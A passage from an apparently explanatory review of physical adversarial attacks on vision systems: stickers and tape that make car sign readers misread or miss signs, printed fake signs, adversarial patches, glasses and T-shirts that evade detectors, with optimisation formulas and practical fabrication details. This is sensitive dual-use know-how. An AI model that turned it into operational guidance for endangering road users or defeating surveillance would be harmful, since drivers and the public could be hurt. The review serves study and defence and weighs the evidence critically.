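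The press release, MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, nevertheless began with a terrorist who alters a bomb to get it past airport security. It claimed that the method could produce a bomb that a network would classify as a tomato. Further down, it cautioned that there was no evidence of anyone doing such things, that 3D printing was slow and expensive, and that airports use X-rays. The use of X-rays is a serious objection to the scenario, because EOT changed only the colours on the turtle's surface. An X-ray scanner measures how strongly materials absorb radiation, so a coloured pattern would barely show up.

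Athalye's own examples were closer to what the team had tested, because they involved ordinary cameras. He suggested to Vanian that burglars might wear T-shirts that made a security camera mistake them for trucks, though he conceded this was speculation. The experiment makes the idea plausible, but a T-shirt creases and moves with its wearer, and a security camera may use a detector rather than a classifier. After the Cloud Vision attack, his colleague Logan Engstrom told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that there had been no notable incidents yet but the attack was "very much a real concern".

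Athalye and colleagues made somewhat more cautious claims in the 2018 version of the turtle paper than in the 2017 version. In 2017, they wrote that they "definitively show that adversarial examples pose a real threat in the physical world". In the 2018 conclusion, they wrote that their results "suggest" a practical concern for real systems.

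## Stickers on stop signs: the 2017 experiment and the dispute over it

The turtle showed that an adversarial object can fool a classifier from many angles, but Lu and colleagues had questioned whether adversarial examples would work on a car approaching a stop sign. In July 2017, the same month as their paper, a team from four American universities described stop signs that an image classifier mislabelled from many distances and angles. The dispute that followed lasted about a year and was largely about whether an attack on a classifier reveals much about cars.

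### A drive towards a printed sign

Besides photographing small prints, Lu and colleagues attached poster-size altered signs to a real stop sign. They fixed a webcam to the windscreen of a Lincoln MK-Z and drove towards the sign several times while YOLO, an open-source detector, processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in the rest. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

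The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. From a metre and a half, YOLO detected 27% of the small prints altered by one attack, but only 28% of the unaltered ones. Because it missed most of the unaltered signs, it was a poor test of the attack. Lu and colleagues also conceded that much of their attack on YOLO was directed at outputs unrelated to stop signs. Their experiment counts against the idea that the printed attacks of the time threatened a passing car, but it could not rule out a better attack.

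### How the team made the stickers

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) described the better attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, an early version of the paper with the stickered stop sign. They called their method Robust Physical Perturbations. Like the turtle's makers, they looked for one perturbation that would work across many views, but they used photographs of a real sign instead of simulated views.

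The researchers took 34 photographs from different distances and angles and in different light. They cropped each one to the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels, the size their classifier accepts. Then they chose a mask $M$, a grid of ones and zeros marking where changes were allowed. The mask kept the perturbation off the background, which an attacker cannot repaint. Its shape could also imitate graffiti, so that passers-by would dismiss the result as vandalism.

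With photographs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and target label $y^*$, a program then searched for the perturbation

$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \text{NPS}(M \cdot \delta) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} J\big(f_\theta(x_i + M \cdot \delta),\, y^*\big)$$

The loss $J$ is low when the classifier is confident in the target label, here "Speed Limit 45". Because the program adds up the loss over all the photographs, a pattern that works in only a few of them has a high total loss. The first term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

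The middle term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Evtimov and colleagues took it from the work on eyeglass frames:

$$\text{NPS}(\delta) = \sum_{\hat{p} \in \delta}\; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

For each colour $\hat{p}$ in the pattern, the formula multiplies together that colour's distances from all the printable colours $P$. The product is zero if the colour matches any of them. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0, 0.5 and 1, a grey of 0.5 would score zero, while a grey of 0.25 would score 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.047.

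The team printed the altered stop sign at full size, cut out the changed regions and used the rest of the print as a stencil for placing them on a real sign.

The first stickers spelled "LOVE" and "HATE" above and below the word "STOP", and they worked only part of the time. The team suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that hardly influenced the classifier. To find the influential parts, they let the program make changes anywhere on the sign but adjusted the penalty to favour altering few pixels. The changes gathered in a few small regions, which the team covered with rectangles to produce the two black and two white stickers in the famous photograph.

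The team made some adjustments by hand. Ordinary white paper looked too dark on camera, so they switched to photo paper. Shrinking the pictures blurred the stickers into their surroundings, so they made the stickers larger than the program had specified. Evtimov and colleagues credit these adjustments for their reported success rates, which therefore reflect both the algorithm and skilled manual work.

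### What the classifier made of the signs

The team knew of no public classifier for American road signs, so they trained a small one on 4,597 pictures. It distinguished 17 types of sign and labelled 91% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They cropped every picture to the sign before classifying it.

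A September 2017 version of the paper added a second classifier, trained on German signs plus American stop signs, and tests from a moving car.

| Altered sign and target label | Stationary, July version | Stationary, September version | From a moving car, September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a full-size poster, "Speed Limit 45" | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| Stop sign with "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers, "Speed Limit 45" | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 | Not tested |
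| Stop sign with four rectangular stickers, "Speed Limit 45" | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 |
| Right-turn sign under a poster with a faded arrow, "Stop" | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | Not tested |
| Stop sign with stickers computed for the second classifier, "Speed Limit 80" | Not tested | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 |

Accounts of the experiment can give different figures without being wrong. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), a summary by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, gives 100% for the poster and 66% for stickers. The 66% figure is for the lettered stickers; the four rectangles achieved 100% in the stationary test and 84.8% from the car.

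That 100% comes from 15 photographs, and some were close calls. With the rectangles on the sign, the classifier's average confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was 62.4%, compared with 96.8% for "Stop" on the clean sign. In one photograph from 5 feet, the wrong label led by only 37% to 31%. The team estimated that a car travelling at 30 mph needs at least 45 feet to stop, so it would have to start braking before it reached the farthest of the 15 camera positions.

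The researchers ran the moving-car tests in a mostly empty car park, with a team member holding the sign, and classified every tenth frame of two videos. The rectangles failed to fool the classifier only when the car was within about 5 feet of the sign, too close to react in time. This result was far better evidence against the objection about moving cameras than the stationary photographs were, at least for a classifier that receives neatly cropped signs.

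### Cropped signs and whole streets

Evtimov and colleagues assumed that a vehicle uses a detector to find a sign and a separate classifier to read it. The stickers could make such a vehicle misread a sign even if the detector worked perfectly. The researchers wrote in July that their results implied "immediate security and safety concerns" wherever neural networks control objects such as cars.

The researchers' own list of frequently asked questions, advertised on the paper's first page, was more cautious. *Fortune* quoted it on 2 September 2017 in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (Morris, 2017): "this attack would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars." The team had thus disclaimed the most alarming reading of its work within weeks. Others had already adopted that reading, as shown by the title of a post on the well-known security blog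 Schneier on Security, *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017).

In October, Lu and colleagues ran the published pictures and videos of the same signs through two common object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, without retraining either. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reports that both detectors found the stop sign in every picture and, in the videos, found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Both also found the signs in full-resolution videos that Evtimov's team later supplied. The paper gives no detection rates because Lu and colleagues thought the effect too strong to need statistical tests.

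They offered several explanations, some of them openly speculative. Cropping a picture closely and resizing it removes much of the effect of distance, since near and far signs end up the same size, and puts the stickers in nearly the same part of every picture. A detector draws its own boxes, which are imprecise. Under a common scoring rule, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, so the stickers may reach the labelling stage off-centre or at the wrong size.

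A detector can also use the sign's surroundings. In their July tests, Lu and colleagues had found that YOLO recognised 30% of unaltered stop signs in full photographs but only 11% after they cropped the photographs to the sign. The 32-by-32 picture may also have made the attack easier, because an attacker has few pixels to overcome.

The October result showed that signs which fool a classifier of cropped sign images do not necessarily fool a system that looks for signs in a street. It did not refute the classifier experiment. Lu and colleagues said that detectors might not be immune, but that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical adversarial example that fooled one.

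### Stickers that hid the sign

Members of the sticker team produced such evidence in 2018, and their changes to the method support part of Lu's explanation. In early trials for *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, their patterns failed when the sign moved from its original place in the picture, so they had the program place and rotate the sign at random while it searched for a pattern.

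They also needed a new objective. YOLO v2, the version they attacked, divides a picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 boxes. If any box keeps a high enough score for "stop sign", the detector still reports the sign. The program therefore minimised

$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\, b}\; P\big(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the detector gives to label $y$, here "stop sign", in box $b$ of cell $s$. Lowering the highest of these values below the detection threshold makes the sign disappear from the detector's output. The team also replaced the penalty on the size of the changes with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns worked from farther away.

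The researchers tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one near the top and one near the bottom. They computed the patterns for YOLO v2, then ran recorded videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attacks transferred to it. Each video began 30 feet from the sign and ended when the sign left the frame.

| Altered sign and setting | Frames in which YOLO v2 missed it | Frames in which Faster R-CNN missed it |
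|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

In July, Lu and colleagues had proposed taking a majority vote over the frames of a video. Outdoors, such a vote would have missed the stickered sign with YOLO v2 but found it with Faster R-CNN, which recognised it 81% of the time. An attacker who did not know which detector a car used could not rely on the stickers to work. The paper reporting these results gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so ordinary detector errors may account for some of the misses with each detector.

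In preliminary tests of the opposite error, the team put several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall. YOLO v2 reported nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. In separate work, *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) attacked Faster R-CNN directly, using posters that replaced the whole sign.

The October position had rested mainly on the lack of any physical example that fooled a detector, and the 2018 experiments produced such examples. The new stickers hid the sign from the detector instead of changing its label. The finding about the original stickers still stood. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, says that those signs were not currently dangerous to detectors, but that detectors are vulnerable to other attacks. It describes detectors as more common than classifiers in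 autonomous vehicles.

### What remained open at the end of 2018

By the end of 2018, researchers had shown that a printed pattern could fool a known classifier on images taken from a moving car, and that another could hide a stop sign from a known detector at short range. None of them had tested a car whose own software had to find the sign, read it and decide whether to brake. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* lists moving vehicles and complete control systems among the questions for later work. The sticker experiments also included none of the other sources of information that Tech Policy Lab mentions for cars, such as laser sensors, radar and GPS.

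Evtimov and colleagues thought that people would take the stickers for ordinary vandalism, but they had not asked anyone and said that a user study might be necessary. They also did not know whether a physical attack could succeed without full knowledge of the classifier. Some patterns transferred to Faster R-CNN in tests, which partly answered that question.

Several of the researchers worked at the University of Washington, where lecture slides on the project from autumn 2018 still listed as an open question whether systems in practical use were vulnerable. More than six years later, a press release announcing sticker tests on consumer vehicles described the danger as previously "only theorized" (UC Irvine, 2025).

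## Attacks tested on cars in production

Three teams fooled equipment in production cars in 2019 and 2020. Such tests are harder to arrange than laboratory ones. Carmakers keep the weights of their sign readers secret, so attackers have to develop an attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the one in the car. They may also see no result except a symbol on the dashboard.

### A speed-sign reader on a test track

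In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics company, attacked the sign reader of an unnamed car. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time could read only those. They computed the perturbations on their own networks with a version of EOT, the method behind the turtle. They used only shades of grey so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage.

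The team expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to transfer, and printing hundreds of full-size signs was impractical, so they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television. They photographed the screen from various positions and ran the photographs through a second network. About 100 candidates fooled that network from more than 90% of the usable positions. The team chose a smaller set by hand, printed it and placed the signs around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove past at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network.

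About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Some produced the speed limit the team had chosen. Others unexpectedly froze the reader for about a minute, which the team also counted as a success. The 40% applies only to signs that had survived two rounds of selection, so a pattern picked at random would do much worse. A real attacker could repeat that selection, though, and would then have a sign that worked nearly every time. The paper reports neither a reply from the carmaker nor any effect on the car's speed. Since the car model is unnamed, outsiders cannot tell whether later cars share the weakness.

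### Road markings and a strip of tape

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) concerns lane keeping. The lab, part of a Chinese technology company, tested a Tesla Model S 75, according to CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot*. It first found that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, coped well with damaged lane markings. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* attributes this to training on many broken and partly hidden lines. Making Autopilot detect a fake lane was easier than hiding a real one. The lab reported that the car steered into the oncoming lane when three small stickers were placed on the road. However, Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the fake lane in real driving conditions.

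The lab also switched on the car's automatic wipers by displaying an image on a television in front of the windscreen. It steered the car with a wireless gamepad as well, but that attack required breaking into the car's computers and did not use adversarial examples.

Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack with updates in 2017 and 2018. It dismissed the wiper test as unrealistic and said the road stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had apparently patched the security bugs, but Tesla did not claim in its statement to have fixed the problem with lane stickers, so the statement is not evidence that the stickers would fail on later cars.

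In the third test, described in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers at the security company McAfee reproduced the sticker attack on stop signs with a webcam. They then switched to speed limit signs because cars did not yet brake for stop signs by themselves. Four computed stickers made the camera in a 2016 Tesla read 35 mph as 85. The researchers removed stickers to find out when the attack would fail, and ended up with one piece of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. The camera still read 85. When the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

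The attack affected 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X cars with an EyeQ3 camera from the supplier Mobileye. McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019, and neither announced plans to change the existing system. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such signs, and a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear vulnerable in what McAfee called very limited tests. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read signs.

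Mobileye told Gizmodo that it did not consider the tape an adversarial attack, because the altered sign could confuse a human eye too. The tape does meet the usual definition, since someone placed it to cause an error. But Mobileye had a point about the test, because reading a lengthened 3 as an 8 is a much more ordinary mistake than reading a stop sign as a speed limit. It is stranger that the car accepted a limit of 85 mph where the posted limit had been 35.

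McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time". Its head of threat research, Steve Povolny, told Fortune (2020) that attackers were unlikely to use the method before cars became truly autonomous. Brad Templeton complained in *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign* (2020) that the coverage had frightened the public about an attack unlikely to endanger anyone. The robotics professor Missy Cummings stressed in the same Fortune story that the weakness was not specific to Tesla or Mobileye.

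One of McAfee's reassurances no longer holds. According to *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025), several production models now use the signs and lights they detect to control their speed. Ford's commercial vehicles can send the speed limits they read from signs to cruise control, and Tesla's Autopilot can respond to stop signs and traffic lights.

### Thirty tests on four cars

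Each of these teams tested its own attack on very few vehicles, so the results are weak evidence about cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the results at a security conference in February 2025.

Wang and colleagues chose attacks that hide a sign, since these most directly disable a car's sign recognition system. One was the 2018 sticker attack that made detectors miss a stop sign, and the others dated from 2019 and 2022. No team had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors. In checks on research detectors, the copies performed about as well as the originals or better. The researchers used two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to compute the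 patterns for each attack, then stuck printed copies on stop signs and 25 mph signs.

Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, with one car able to read both. The researchers tested six patterns on each of these five functions. They set up the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past three times for each pattern. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when a driver would need it, either before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign.

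| Car and sign | Patterns that hid the sign, out of six | Did the car remember the sign for 60 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, 25 mph sign | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, 25 mph sign | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, 25 mph sign | 0 | Yes |

All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same attacks had transferred to other research detectors 51.6% of the time on average.

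The results in the original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would work on these cars. The 2018 stickers had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, yet one version hid the stop sign from Car 2 every time. The 2022 attack had the highest, 89.8%, and had reportedly also worked against a commercial car, but it failed in every test here. So a product can be more vulnerable to an attack than research models are, even though most attacks on most products fail. Wang and colleagues could not determine why Car 2's stop sign function was so weak, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer designs.

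The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands and included the fifth only to disguise which four it had tested. The team informed all the makers and agreed not to link results to particular cars, so a buyer cannot find out which model is Car 2.

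### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is a feature they call spatial memorization. They parked each car, displayed a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past where the sign had stood. Three of the four car models still treated the sign as present. Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the spot.

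This memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. To hide a sign, a pattern must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

Suppose an attack has a probability $p = 0.9$ of working at each of ten independent moments. Hiding a real sign requires success at all ten, so it works 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. Faking a sign requires only one success, so it fails once in ten billion attempts. Even a poor attack with $p = 0.1$ would produce a fake sign 65% of the time, but would almost never hide a real one.

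In practice $p$ changes with distance. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ stretches, measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each, and estimate the chance of hiding the sign as

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

where $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to store a detection. They applied this to stop signs at speeds of 25 to 35 mph, with attacks made for a known detector. The averages in the first column are of the kind that earlier papers had reported.

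| Attack | Average success over 30 metres | Success in the worst 5-metre stretch | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| 2019 attack | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| 2022 attack | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

An attack with a decent average success rate can therefore be nearly useless if it is weak in one stretch. The last estimate is higher than the success rate in the worst stretch because a car at 30 mph crosses five metres in less than 0.4 seconds, which may be too little time to store the sign.

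The formula wrongly treats successive moments as independent. A pattern that works from 20 metres will usually work from 19, which makes hiding easier and faking harder than calculated. On the roof, every combination succeeded in either all three runs or none, so the outcome seems to have depended mostly on the car and the pattern.

Memory also cannot explain all the failures, since every attack failed on Car 1, which had no memory, and the only car fooled was Car 2, which did. Driving speed may have mattered too. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, the car park's limit, which gave each car six times as long to detect the sign as it would have had at 30 mph. In the example with $p = 0.9$, ten moments would become 60, and the chance of hiding the sign throughout would fall from 35% to 0.2%. The tests may therefore understate how often these attacks would work on a road.

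Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that swap one sign for another, so the study also leaves open the most famous claim, that stickers can make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They note that the effect of memory on such attacks would depend on whether a car lets a later reading replace an earlier one.

### What the university announced

Unlike the paper, UC Irvine's press release began by saying that researchers had shown "for the first time" that stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause possibly hazardous driving. The version on the computer science school's website gives no success rates and does not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations failed. None of the 18 combinations with speed limit signs worked. The cars had human drivers, and the experiment measured what appeared on a display, not how a car drove.

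McAfee had already used stickers on a speed limit sign to fool a production car five years earlier. The number of cars and attacks was new. The release also describes some vehicles detecting nonexistent signs, but the paper tested fake signs only on research detectors. The release does explain sign memory correctly, and quotes Wang as saying that the feature makes hiding a sign harder and faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". However, its headline and first paragraph suggest nearly the opposite of the paper's main measurement.

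### Fake signs on real cars

Later work supports the prediction about fake signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or logos but that detectors label as road signs. Some of the pictures include pandas. They drove two production cars from unnamed leading brands past the pictures, ten times in each set-up. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. The overall success rate was 97%. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign of the kind the detector reported.

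Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* quotes an account of researchers who inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard's video. Showing the sign for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled a Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough to fool a Mobileye device.

A single detection may put a symbol on a dashboard, but getting the car to act on a fake sign is harder, because the detection has to come early enough to change how the car drives. Ma and colleagues also tested fake stop signs in a driving simulator, where their own made the car stop every time and three older fakes never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range, because the simulated car recognised the older fakes too late for them to affect its decisions.

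Much of the research still does not test cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, tests a new sticker attack on research classifiers with signs printed on A4 paper. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) suggests that the industry worries less about attacks than academics do. Among the survey respondents who raised the subject, 84% (16 of 19) did academic work, but so few people are weak evidence about a whole industry.

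### What stands between a misread sign and a crash

The simplest check on a misread speed limit is to compare it with a map. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph and the camera reads 85, the software can reject the camera's reading. Fortune reported in 2020 that carmakers were adding map data, and Mobileye told CBS News that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone. The check fails where the map is out of date or a temporary sign has changed the limit. It may also be less common than people assume. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands that offered sign reading, and the websites and manuals of 12 mentioned only a camera. Maps could not have helped the cars in their own tests, because no map showed the signs on the roof.

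Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, are little use for reading the number on a flat sign, but they can detect the crossing car that makes a missed stop sign dangerous. Attackers can target these sensors too. UC Irvine (2021) described research on objects designed to escape detection by both cameras and lidar. UC Irvine's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* reports weaknesses in nine commercial lidar systems.

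The planning software, which chooses the car's speed and path, can also limit the damage. It can cap the speed at what is plausible for the street, or brake for traffic regardless of the signs. The Tesla in McAfee's test had a weak version of this protection, since it adopted the false limit only after the driver double-tapped the lever.

Tesla's answer to Keen Lab relied on the driver as the last safeguard, but a robotaxi has no driver. In 2024 an Arizona video maker, Jason Carr, stopped Waymo robotaxis by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. Carscoops reports that he repeated the test from the pavement after commenters suggested that the car had only been yielding to a pedestrian. An OECD database lists the incident as *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) and records no actual harm. Stopping by mistake is usually safer than failing to stop, but not on a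 fast road with traffic close behind.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) also describes unneeded braking. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was to an autonomous vehicle behind it that judged distance with a pair of cameras, and the error was large enough to trigger braking. They ran tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed site, and developed software changes to prevent the error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that repeated patterns such as the stripes of a fence can cause the same problem without an attacker.

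## Adversarial patches, clothing and makeup as protest against surveillance

The stop-sign stickers from the 2017 experiment and the turtle's colours were each designed for one object. In December 2017, five Google researchers published *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which describes a pattern that an attacker can put beside almost any object. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a public research classifier, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a sticker printed with the pattern on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Within two years, other researchers had made boards and T-shirts that hid people from detectors. Artists had been painting faces for a similar purpose since 2010.

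### The toaster patch

A classifier gives one label to a photograph that may show several things, so it has to learn which is most prominent. Brown and colleagues think their patch exploits this by being far more prominent to the network than any real object. The patch can work without lowering the raw score for "banana". If it raised the raw score for "toaster" to five points above that, for example, the softmax would give "toaster" about 148 times as much confidence as "banana", or roughly 99% if the other labels are negligible.

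To make the patch, a program pasted it into many photographs at random positions, angles and sizes. Write $A(p, x, l, t)$ for the photograph $x$ with the patch $p$ at position $l$, after a rotation or resizing $t$. With "toaster" as the target label $\hat{y}$, the program looked for

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

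This is a version of Expectation Over Transformation, the method used to make the turtle. It also averages over photographs, so the patch cannot depend on what else is in the picture, and it sets no limit on how much the attacker may change.

Dropping that limit made the attack portable. An attacker usually has to compute an invisible perturbation for a particular picture or object, and a camera may not pick it up. The patch is bold enough to print, and its user doesn't need to know the scene or the lighting. One skilled person can compute it and share the file. The paper includes a sticker for readers to print, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. Brown and colleagues argue that many attackers would not mind being noticed, since no person checks every picture that a system processes, and passers-by might take the sticker for art. They also disguised a patch as a tie-dye design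 with a peace sign, and it remained largely effective.

The researchers tested patches at several sizes, each on 400 photographs, and found that a patch has to be fairly large to work reliably on a network it was not made for. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was much less effective than the patch. The paper plots the success rates as curves but gives no figures for particular sizes. It also cites an attack that fooled a classifier on most pictures by changing one pixel in a 32-by-32 picture, about 0.1% of the area, though that attack computed a new change for each picture and accepted any wrong label.

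Brown and colleagues also tried their printed patch on Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app for phones. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The famous banana photograph shows a white-box attack, which relies on access to the model's internals. The weaker Demitasse result is a better guide to what someone who prints a patch without that access could expect.

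They predicted that a detector would label the patch a toaster and still find everything else in the scene. However, a patch designed for detectors can make them miss the other objects too. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes one by Liu and colleagues that did this wherever it was placed in the picture. It cut YOLO's average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

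### Glasses, boards and T-shirts

An earlier wearable attack, from 2016, used printed glasses against face recognition. Sharif and colleagues printed the fronts of the glasses on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair and attached them to ordinary frames. The pattern covered about 6.5% of the face image. The researchers wanted the glasses to be inconspicuous, so that a shopper who disliked face recognition in stores could plausibly blame the software for failing to recognise her.

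The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. A system can also reject uncertain matches. When Sharif and colleagues required a confidence of at least 0.85, the success rate for impersonating Milla Jovovich fell from 88% to 48%, and for Clive Owen from 16% to zero. To test Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, they added the glasses to pictures digitally rather than having people wear them. Even randomly coloured frames, with no optimisation, stopped Face++ from recognising some of the faces. A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), reports more robust and less conspicuous frames.

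Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to stop software from detecting a person at all, whereas glasses interfere with identifying a face. They designed a patterned board, about 40 cm square, to hold in front of the body. It targeted YOLO v2 with a method much like the one behind the 2018 stickers that hid a stop sign from the same detector. People differ in shape, pose and clothing, and so vary far more than stop signs do, so the researchers computed the pattern from photographs of many different pedestrians.

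With the best pattern pasted into test photographs, YOLO v2 found only 26% of the people it had found before. With a square of random noise instead, it still found 87%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. Another pattern came out looking like a teddy bear, and the detector tended to report a teddy bear instead of a person. These figures come from digital pictures. For the printed board, Thys and colleagues provide only filmed examples and say it seems to work quite well if the holder keeps it in the right place. They add that a T-shirt with such a pattern might one day make its wearer "virtually invisible" to cameras that use YOLO.

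Cloth turned out to be harder than cardboard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern made with Thys's method on a T-shirt and filmed the wearer walking. It hid the wearer in only 18% of frames. To find out how a moving shirt folds, they printed a checkerboard on one, filmed people walking in it and tracked the corners of the squares. They then modelled the displacement of any point $\mathbf{p} = (\phi, \psi)$ on the cloth as

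$$\Delta(\mathbf{p}) = a_0 + a_1 \phi + a_2 \psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\lVert \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i - \mathbf{p} \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

The first three terms shift, stretch or tilt the whole pattern, and the sum bends it locally around the tracked corners $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_i$. The program then searched for a pattern that worked under many such distortions, as the turtle's makers had done for many angles.

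| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | YOLO v2, new places and people | YOLO v2, all tests | Faster R-CNN, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys's method | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| Xu's method without folds | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% | 26% |
| Xu's method with folds | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% | 47% |

The percentages are shares of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer, a measure that overstates how well the shirt hides someone. At 57%, the detector would still find a person in about 129 frames of a ten-second walk filmed at 30 frames a second, and a system that needs only one detection would raise the alarm. As with the remembered road signs, the wearer has to stay hidden the whole time the camera is filming.

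The shirt worked well only within about four metres of the camera and 20 degrees of straight ahead. At 30 degrees the wearer's body hid part of the pattern, and beyond seven metres the camera could not capture it clearly. A camera high on a wall across the street would usually be outside those limits. When the wearer sat down, the shirt's success rate fell to 32%. In digital tests, shirts designed for one detector fooled the other only 10% to 13% of the time.

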